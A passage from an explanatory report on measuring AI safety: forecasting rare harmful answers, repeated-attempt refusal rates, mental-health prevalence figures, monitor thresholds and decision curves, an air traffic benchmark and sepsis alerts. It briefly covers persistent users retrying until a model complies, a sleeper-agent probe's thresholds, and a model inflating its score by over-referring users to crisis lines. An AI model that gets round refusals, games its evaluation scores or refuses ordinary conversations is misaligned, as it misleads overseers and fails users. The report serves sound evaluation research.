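Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the odds that the most effective query succeeds, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the tester sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the model would almost certainly pass them all. Yet among 100,000 similar queries, the tester should expect to find one that gets a harmful answer about one time in ten.

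To make such a forecast, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for high enough scores

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the share they need, such as 1 in 100,000.

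The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using as few as 100 queries, the researchers forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

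The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test because each line is fitted to only ten points. Accuracy improved with larger tests, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

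Queries that each look safe can together create a large risk. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore use the whole range of elicitation probabilities to forecast this combined risk, in addition to the risk from the worst query.

Like the 3/n bound, the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt, but someone who rewrites a request after reading a refusal may find a weak point much sooner than random queries would. Most of the experiments measured the probability of only one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute, so they leave out other harmful answers to the same query. The method therefore seems best suited to warning developers that a model with no failures in testing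 will soon produce some as it handles more queries, and its forecasts of low risk deserve less trust.

### Passing once and passing every time

Repeating a test shows whether a failure rate comes from a few requests that always fail or from many that fail occasionally. Take two invented models that both refuse 97% of harmful requests:

| | Model A always answers 3% of requests | Model B answers any request 3% of the time |
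|---|---|---|
| Requests refused on one attempt | 97% | 97% |
| Refused four times in a row | 97% | 89% |
| Refused twenty times in a row | 97% | 54% |

A test with one attempt per request gives models A and B the same score. But a user who keeps trying has a 46% chance of getting an answer from B within twenty attempts, while A will keep refusing most requests. The developer can fix A by finding the requests it answers, but B's failures have no obvious pattern to fix.

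A recent benchmark of simple tasks revealed many intermittent failures in the best current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

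All five models solved every group at least once, so they had the ability each task needed but didn't use it reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't measure safety, and its questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy ones, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. Still, it shows how much a single-attempt score can overstate reliability, even when that score is near 100%.

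Models may refuse requests more or less consistently than they count mugs. Karne's study of safety filters counted a request as answered if any of eight responses complied, a stricter standard that a persistent attacker would apply. A refusal benchmark could use the same eight responses to publish both that rate and the share of individual responses that complied.

### Rare conversations among 800 million users

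A tiny share of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Raicu, an internet ethicist, noted in a comment on the announcement that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that size, the first group would include about 560,000 people a week, and the other two about 1.2 million each. Some people belong to more than one group, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

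Small detection errors could change these estimates a lot. A detector that found every user with signs of psychosis or mania but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would double the true count.

On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time. The remaining 9% comes from deliberately hard cases, so it would be wrong to apply it to 1.2 million people and conclude that there are 108,000 bad responses a week.

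OpenAI does report on live traffic, but only the relative change from the August version of GPT-5. It estimates that responses falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% less common in conversations about suicide. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With one response a week for each of 1.2 million people, the first would leave 42,000 bad responses a week and the second 4,200. For OpenAI's child abuse image classifier, a comparison of two tools likewise left the number of missed images unknown.

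The size of the improvement also depends on the measure:

| Fall in undesired responses | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic, from the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated test, from the previous GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Clinicians' ratings, from GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The second row comes from the published compliance rates, which rose from 27% to 92%, from 77% to 91% and from 50% to 97%. The clinicians compared GPT-5 with an older model, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others. But a reader who saw only the automated test results would expect a far larger improvement than the clinicians found.

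The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. A compliance rate such as 92% is therefore hard to interpret, because a different panel might have called some of those responses undesirable. A large change between versions is more convincing than either version's exact rate.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and which claims that measurement supports. Here OpenAI measured automated verdicts on a chosen set of difficult conversations. The result supports the claim that the new model handles such conversations better than the old one, but not a claim about ordinary use.

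### What a system card should report

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Those scores help Anthropic decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, so a pass rate that leaves out severity is incomplete by that definition.

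Anthropic gives more specific advice to outside researchers who apply for its grants. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks them to measure harmful answers and excessive refusals, to break results down by severity and to check automated graders against human experts. OpenAI's October 2025 post meets some of these standards:

| What to report | OpenAI's post |
|---|---|
| Results by category | yes, for three areas of mental health |
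| Uncertainty | sample sizes, but no confidence intervals |
| Severity | no separate results by severity |
| Excessive refusals | no separate rate |
| Hard cases | difficult conversations, with a separate test of long ones |
| Human judgement | clinicians' ratings and how often they agreed |

The missing refusal rate matters because a model could raise its compliance score by sending every sad user to a crisis line. People who wanted to talk about an ordinary bad day would get a worse response, and the score wouldn't show it.

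The guidance also suggests at least 100 items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simple ones. These sizes are reasonable for comparing models, but a test of 100 conversations with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 3%. Averaging scores over several attempts, as recommended, reduces noise but gives models A and B from the earlier example the same 97%, so a card should also state how many requests the model answered at least once.

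Anthropic lists saturation as another common fault: a test becomes so easy that leading models all score about the same. Developers respond by writing harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, includes new, more difficult tests of the model's safeguards. Harder tests better distinguish good models from very good ones, but each change makes the scores harder to compare with last year's. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a developer needs a second test drawn at random from real traffic. Keeping an old, saturated test is also worthwhile, because a new failure on it would show that something had gone wrong in training.

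For one category of severe harm, a card could put the necessary figures in a few lines. The numbers here are invented:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Test | 600 severe requests, ten attempts each |
| Harmful responses | 5 of 6,000 (0.08%) |
| Requests answered at least once | 3 of 600 (0.5%; 95% interval 0.1% to 1.5%) |
| Worst request | answered in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Similar but harmless requests refused | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%; 95% interval 2.9% to 5.4%) |
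| Share of real queries in this category | 1 in 2,000 |

The usual summary of this test would be a pass rate of 99.9%. From the fuller version, a reader can work out that a million queries would include about 500 such requests and produce about 0.4 harmful responses, if users ask once and their requests resemble the test. The reader can also see that one request gets a harmful response almost a third of the time, which anyone who found it could exploit. The developer might reasonably publish that request's success rate but keep its wording private.

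### The case for a simple pass rate

Simple rates have advantages. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Because one organization runs the same tests on every model, a buyer can compare models from competing developers, which system cards don't allow when each developer writes its own tests. Including harmless requests also stops a model from getting a top score by refusing everything.

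Pass rates are also easy for an outside tester to measure, since they require only access to the model and a list of prompts. Estimating exposure requires knowing how common each kind of request is, which the developer knows best and may not publish. WildChat can substitute for that information, but the researchers who used it warn that it is biased.

The strongest argument for pass rates is that they are hard to adjust after the fact. If the tester fixes the prompts and grading rules in advance, a developer can't easily revise a disappointing result. An estimate of expected harm has many more inputs, and a developer who dislikes the result can revise the prevalence, the severity weights or the number of users. In the copyright example, assuming severe awards or a much larger platform raises the annual cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and all of those assumptions could be defended.

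Some safety researchers have a deeper objection to expected-harm estimates. They argue that AI failures arise from interactions between people, organizations and software, so multiplying one component's failure rate by a prevalence may give false assurance. The 210-benchmark review replies that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, and that engineers there still use rough probabilities to find the largest risks, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. This seems to justify using estimates to set priorities, but not publishing a single figure for expected harm.

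Simple rates also involve weights. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 93%. Weighting the two rates equally gives both models an average of 89%, although the second lets through more than seven times as many harmful requests. This equal weighting, like the choice of prompts, is easy to overlook because the tester chose it before anyone saw the results. Developers can also game pass rates by training a model on prompts like those in a public test.

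Developers could fix the severity levels and weights before a test and publish the unweighted counts with the result. This would keep most of the protection against adjusting the score later. Readers who distrust the weights could apply their own, and anyone could still calculate the pass rate.

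## Air traffic control: scoring errors by their consequences

When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to climb, a wrong altitude can put two aircraft on the same path, while a mistake in the control tower's name rarely matters. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) tests how well language models extract such details and weights them by importance, using severity weights from people who work in air traffic control. A team led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore presented it in October at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, according to Voss's *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (2026).

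Voss also reports that models can score a perfect 1.0 for meaning and still get a runway number or an altitude wrong. A wrong runway does lower the score on the benchmark's main conventional measure, an F1 that accepts an item only if its text and label both match exactly. But that score can stay high despite a serious error. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.889 on an instruction to climb, although it had lost the callsign (the aircraft's radio name), so nobody could tell which aircraft should climb.

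### How the score works

The main test has 500 transmissions, which five controllers labelled by hand. The labels give the actions in each transmission, such as a change of altitude, and the details that go with them. A separate group of 40 controllers, 30 from China and five each from Singapore and India, answered a questionnaire. They did not label the test set, as Voss suggests. They rated from 0 to 10 how serious an error in each kind of detail would be, and the researchers grouped the average ratings into a few weights:

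| Detail | Average rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign, altitude, runway | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway, waypoint | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Condition, such as "after landing" | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The controller's or tower's name was not in the questionnaire, and the researchers gave it a weight of 0.2.

A simple weighted score divides the weight of the details the model recovered by the total weight. The researchers prefer a geometric score, which a single omission can bring close to zero. Write w for each detail's weight, and let m be 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if not. Then

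geometric score = exp(Σ w log(ε + m) / Σ w)

where ε is 0.00001 and prevents the logarithm of zero. Recovered details add almost nothing to the sum, so the formula reduces to ε raised to the power of the share of weight missed. If the model misses the whole action, the score is zero.

One of the paper's examples tells an Air Malta flight to turn to a new heading and contact the tower on a new frequency. The four details have a total weight of 2.4, and the scores for missing one of them are:

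| Missing detail | Share of weight missed | Simple weighted score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's name | 8% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Frequency | 17% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Heading | 33% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Callsign | 42% | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Ordinary F1 would treat all four omissions alike. The size of the geometric penalty depends on ε, which has no operational meaning. The researchers report that varying ε by four orders of magnitude did not change the scores, but by their formula, setting ε to 0.001 would raise the score for missing the frequency from 0.15 to 0.32.

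### What lowered the scores

The researchers tested eight models in April without giving them examples. Five of the results were:

| Model | F1 | Simple weighted score | Geometric score | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |
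| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8.0% |

The researchers call the difference between F1 and the geometric score a "semantic-safety gap". The gap comes almost entirely from the geometric formula, which penalizes incomplete instructions heavily whatever weights the controllers give each detail. GPT-5.4's simple weighted score is higher than its F1, and giving every detail the same weight changes its geometric score only from 0.541 to 0.530.

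Completeness matters in air traffic control because "climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" authorize the same climb at different times. Half of the actions that scored below 0.1 were missing conditions like "after RIVER". When the researchers made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.713.

Some of the apparent omissions are harmless, though. The benchmark expects "turn left" and "heading two eight zero" as separate items, and a model that returns them as one phrase gets no credit for the heading. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of the 93 transmissions with a numerical heading, though it sometimes divided the phrase differently. So the geometric score partly measures whether a model follows the labelling format.

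Controllers' judgements agree better with the geometric score than with F1. Five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs for how well it preserved the instruction's meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score and 0.44 with F1. In another study, controllers chose between two outputs, one with a higher F1 and one that kept a critical detail the other had lost. The geometric score matched their choice 76% of the time and F1 matched it 41% of the time. The design implies that F1 always gave the higher score to the output that had lost the detail. If so, controllers preferred that output in about two pairs out of five. They may not have agreed with the researchers about which details were critical.

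### Why risk-aware training did not close the gap

The researchers also trained three small open models on about 2,000 labelled transmissions. Ordinary training penalizes an error on any word equally. Their risk-aware version multiplies the penalty for words that belong to important details such as altitudes and callsigns. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| | F1 | Geometric score | Everything correct |
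|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.700 | 0.515 | 39.6% |
| Risk-aware training | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58.4% |

Risk-aware training roughly halved the gap between the two scores, compared with ordinary training. Some of that improvement may come from longer training, because the risk-aware model went through the data three times and the other model twice. The risk-aware model still made at least one error in about 42% of transmissions.

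One reason is that the training penalty is a weighted average over words, so a model can reduce it by improving on common details while still dropping a condition. The geometric score requires all the details to be right. A model that recovers each of five details 95% of the time, independently, gets all five only 77% of the time. The researchers also found that trained models still treated conditions as optional additions to an instruction. The paper's description of the training weights doesn't mention conditions.

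A second test shows more clearly that training reduced a model's dangerous errors less than its errors overall. It used readbacks, in which pilots repeat each instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The models had to decide whether each of 1,000 readbacks was correct and, if not, whether the mistake was high, critical or extreme risk. After risk-aware training, the share of Qwen3-8B's severity ratings that were wrong fell from 61.8% to 9.4%, or by 85%. The rate at which it dangerously underrated a mistake fell from 15.7% to 8.3%, or by only 47%.

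Models with similar scores on the first test can also differ widely on the second. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had geometric scores of 0.338 and 0.343, but GPT-4o-mini's dangerous underrating rate was 45.9%, while Qwen-Plus's was 4.9%.

### When to flag a case

The controllers' weights rank errors, but a monitor's operator has to decide when a case is suspicious enough to flag. That depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and q the probability that a case is harmful. Flagging the case costs (1 − q)C on average, and leaving it alone costs qM. Flagging is cheaper when

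qM > (1 − q)C

q > C / (C + M)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything more than 10% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01%.

M should include only the harm that a flag would prevent. A request that a safety filter misses does almost no harm if the model refuses it anyway, which is why Karne measured recall on answered requests separately.

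The rule also requires scores that are accurate probabilities. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) points out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 leaves the area under the curve unchanged but leads to bad decisions. A probe's raw score usually isn't a probability, so the operator has to either convert it to one using labelled cases or directly compare the consequences of errors at several thresholds.

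### Two thresholds for a million conversations

The expected cost per case is

(FN × M + FP × C) / n

where n is the number of cases. Take the million conversations again, 100 of them harmful. Threshold A has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it misses 10 harmful conversations and raises 9,999 false alarms. Threshold B has 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, so it misses 40 and raises about 1,000. The total costs, counted in false alarms, are:

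| Cost of one miss | Flag nothing | Threshold B | Threshold A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 1,000 | 1,400 | 10,099 |
| 100 false alarms | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,999 |
| 300 false alarms | 30,000 | 13,000 | 12,999 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 100,000 | 41,000 | 19,999 |

A catches 30 more harmful conversations than B and raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. A is therefore cheaper only if a miss costs more than about 300 false alarms. In general, the break-even ratio of M to C is

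(difference in false positive rates / difference in recalls) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The first part is 0.009/0.3, or 0.03, and the second is 9,999. If prevalence falls tenfold, to 10 harmful conversations in a million, A catches only three more than B but still raises about 9,000 more false alarms. The break-even point rises to 3,000. All the other break-even points rise tenfold too:

| Cheapest choice | Cost of a miss, 100 harmful in a million | Cost of a miss, 10 harmful in a million |
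|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | under 17 false alarms | under 167 |
| Threshold B | 17 to 300 | 167 to 3,000 |
| Threshold A | 300 to 99,000 | 3,000 to 990,000 |
| Flag everything | over 99,000 | over 990,000 |

An operator who chose A because a miss seemed as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore switch to B if harmful conversations are ten times rarer than expected.

The calculation assumes that the operator can review every case the threshold flags. B produces about 1,060 flags and A about 10,089. If reviewers can read only 1,000, neither threshold is practical, and the operator should rank the cases and review the top 1,000. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a threshold and selecting a fixed number of cases as different problems. When the number of flags is fixed, the monitor with the highest recall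 at that number also has the lowest cost, whatever M is.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare tests over many possible costs in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a method that took account of clinical consequences but needed only the data used to test the model. It starts from the threshold probability p, the lowest chance of harm at which the operator would want to flag a case. By the earlier rule, p is C/(C + M), so p/(1 − p) equals C/M. Net benefit is

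TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

It counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, converted at the operator's own exchange rate. Since every harmful case is either caught or missed, net benefit also equals

prevalence − expected cost / M

The option with the highest net benefit therefore always has the lowest expected loss. Net benefit is easier to interpret, because a value of 50 per million is as good as catching 50 harmful conversations per million with no false alarms. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

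A decision curve plots net benefit against p, with a line for each monitor and for flagging everything or nothing. For the example with 100 harmful conversations, some points on the curves are:

| Threshold probability p | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold A | Threshold B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | −11 | 50 | −10,000 |
| 0.33% | 300 | 57 | 57 | −3,233 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 80 | 59 | −901 |
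| 0.01% | 9,999 | 89 | 60 | 0 |

Net benefit is per million conversations. An operator decides which values of p are reasonable, then looks for the highest line in that range. If the operator is sure that p is below 0.3%, A is better than B, and the operator doesn't need to know exactly how harmful a miss is.

For rare harms, the useful thresholds all lie near the left edge of the decision curve plot. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* therefore plots thresholds only from 0% to 0.6%. A monitor's decision curve may need a logarithmic axis, like the ones Carlini and colleagues recommended for ROC curves.

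### What AI developers say about costs

AI safety tests and monitors rarely seem to come with a figure for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Most use a chosen false positive rate, such as 1%, which only implies such a figure. Anthropic gave none for its sleeper-agent probe. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the 1% threshold was the best of the three it published only if a miss is between about 140 and 5,400 times as bad as a false alarm.

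Machine learning research in general isn't much more explicit about the consequences of errors. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers at two of them. They also show that accuracy is equivalent to expected cost when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which means a threshold probability of 50%.

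The air traffic researchers did publish the weights they used to train models to judge readbacks. An example of an extreme error counted 2.0, a critical one 1.5, a high-risk one 1.0 and a correct readback 0.7, so an extreme error counted less than three times as much as a correct readback. The data contained many errors, so the weights didn't have to compensate for rarity. Still, few people would say that missing a wrong altitude combined with a wrong runway is only three times as bad as querying a correct readback. The weights are training settings, and an operator shouldn't use them as estimates of harm.

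Honesty tests state their costs most clearly, because a penalty for each wrong answer corresponds directly to a confidence threshold.

### Are the costs just guesses?

Nobody can measure exactly how many false alarms one missed case of planned violence is worth, and even experts disagree about simpler comparisons. In an earlier test, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, part of the same team asked five tower controllers in Beijing to rate details in ground-control messages (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026). Conditions got a weight of 0.95, close to the 1.0 for callsigns, but got 0.5 in the later survey of 40 controllers. Part of the difference probably comes from the setting, since conditions in ground control often require an aircraft to stop before a runway. But respondents to the later survey also disagreed with each other. Half said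 that dropping a condition was a high-risk error, and 45% put it in a more serious category.

Vickers and colleagues reply that anyone who uses a test to make decisions must choose a threshold, and that choice implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. An operator who picks B over A has in effect decided that a miss is less bad than 300 false alarms. Writing the number down doesn't make it more of a guess. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* suggests estimating it from common practice. For a monitor, the operator could ask reviewers how many harmless conversations they would be willing to read to find one harmful one.

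A rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is often enough. In the example, B is the best choice if a miss is as bad as anywhere from 17 to 300 false alarms, so two people whose estimates differ tenfold could still agree on it. In the air traffic benchmark, raising or lowering the weights of the most important details by 20% hardly changed any model's score. For rare harms, the estimate of prevalence may be less reliable than the estimate of how bad a miss is, and a tenfold error in either changes the break-even point by the same amount.

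### Who chose the weights?

Weights in a table can look like measurements even when they express moral judgements. Three quarters of the controllers in the larger survey worked in China, and no pilots or passengers took part. The researchers also had to round the average ratings. On a scale where the highest average is 1, they lowered conditions from about 0.58 to 0.5 and raised waypoints from 0.75 to 0.8, which widened the difference from 0.17 to 0.3.

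The two kinds of error may also harm different people. When a chatbot's monitor wrongly suspends an account, most of the harm falls on the user, while a miss may harm somebody who has never used the chatbot. The company that sets the threshold pays the reviewers, so it has a reason to give false alarms more weight. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the relative weight of the two errors is usually subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. Using a single ratio for all users hides such disagreements.

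An unweighted score still involves a judgement, because it treats every error as equally serious. As with system cards, the better remedy is to publish the unweighted counts and say who chose the weights.

### Can small successes offset a disaster?

This objection applies to the air traffic score itself. The geometric formula stops a correct frequency from making up for a missing heading in the same instruction. But the benchmark then averages the scores over all transmissions, so successes can still offset failures elsewhere. Suppose that every transmission is like the Air Malta example:

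| Model | Error | Average geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| X | leaves out the tower's name every time | 0.38 |
| Y | leaves out the heading one time in ten | 0.90 |

Y scores more than twice as high, although it regularly loses track of where an aircraft should fly and X never does.

Expected cost handles this case better because it adds up harm directly. If a missing heading is more than ten times as harmful as a missing tower name, Y is the worse model. An operator can use the same approach for a monitor by giving severe and minor misses different values of M. But the result then depends on the value of M for the worst cases, where the estimate is least reliable. A monitor that misses one more catastrophe can also still have a lower expected cost if it avoids enough false alarms.

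### A minimum recall for the worst category

People who reject that exchange can set a minimum recall for the most serious category, such as 95%, and compare consequence-weighted scores only among monitors that meet it. A monitor that misses too many of the worst cases is then ruled out, however well it handles minor ones.

The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. It doesn't account for how many false alarms come with the extra recall, either. With a minimum of 80%, threshold A passes and B fails, even when harmful conversations are so rare that A raises 3,000 more false alarms for each extra one it catches. The tester also needs many severe cases, because confirming a minimum of 99% takes 299 cases without a miss, as in the bounds for Anthropic's search.

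A worst-case score is a stricter alternative that reports only the lowest recall in any category, so a developer can raise it only by improving the weakest area. But small categories make it unreliable. If a monitor has a true recall of 90% in each of 20 categories, and the test has 30 cases per category, the lowest measured recall will be about 79% on average. Adding categories of the same size would lower it further, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

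Chang and colleagues used a related all-or-nothing rule, which gives a transmission zero if the model gets the action or any critical detail wrong. This rule put GPT-5.1 ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, with 42% of transmissions completely right against 25%, although Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher weighted score (0.69 against 0.68). The rule can also be too strict to show which speech-recognition program is best. GPT-4o-mini scored zero with all five programs when it worked from their output instead of clean transcripts.

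Reporting results over a range of costs preserves more information, and a decision curve shows where the choice of monitor depends on a disputed value. Flores and colleagues also offer a single-number version, which averages the expected cost over only the thresholds that experts consider plausible. This is a reasonable summary when everyone accepts the range. But whoever chooses the range can still influence the result, and a monitor that does badly at the strictest or loosest thresholds could still have the best average.

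For a monitor that has to catch both minor and catastrophic harms, the best approach seems to be to set a minimum recall for the worst category and use a decision curve for the remaining choices. In air traffic control, dropped conditions would be a good candidate for a minimum. GPT-4o-mini's F1 on them in the readback test was 0.08, so either it missed nearly all of them or nearly all of its flags for them were false.

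## Breast cancer and sepsis screening: setting thresholds and counting misses

Hospitals and national screening programmes already check large populations for rare dangers. In the US, hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. England's breast screening programme limits how many women its services call back for more tests and traces cancers that appear after a clear screening result.

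### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often struggle to recognize early. Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. The software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

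Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the counts were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

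The model raised alerts on 18% of stays, with 33% recall and 12% precision. Its accuracy was 79.6%, while a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93.4%.

Staff had already treated most of the 843 patients the sepsis model caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the model raised alerts on about 38 hospital stays for each patient it might have helped. Karne found a similar weakness in text filters, which mostly caught requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

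The 183 patients are 7% of all patients with sepsis, but Jercich's news report, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, describes the 7% as a share of the patients whom clinicians had missed. That group is smaller, so the model's recall within it must have been higher than 7%.

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, and each hospital has to choose its own. That is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it makes the misses harder to defend, because a higher threshold would have caught fewer than the 843 patients caught at the low one. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC.

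Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This could benefit those patients, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But patients benefit only if staff respond, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore all alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

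### Why Epic's own figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, gave two reasons why its result of 0.63 differed from Epic's figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, when they recognized it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

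The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that raised the same concern. The researchers suspected that some of the model's input data reflected what doctors already thought. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks septic, a model that uses the order as input can appear to predict the diagnosis.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

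In an experiment at one emergency department, staff saw the Epic sepsis model's alerts for 285 patients, while the researchers silenced them for another 313. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics sooner, ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports. A model with poor recall can still help the patients it catches if staff are ready to act.

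### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022. The new model trains on each hospital's own records. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to a company statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022).

The largest outside test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and set the threshold at each so that recall was 60%. The last row of the table is a recalculation from their figures:

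| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites. At Michigan, its false positive rate was 17%, the same as in the 2021 study, but recall rose from 33% to 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Precision rose only from 12% to 13%, partly because sepsis was less common in the later study, so someone who tracked only precision would have missed most of the improvement.

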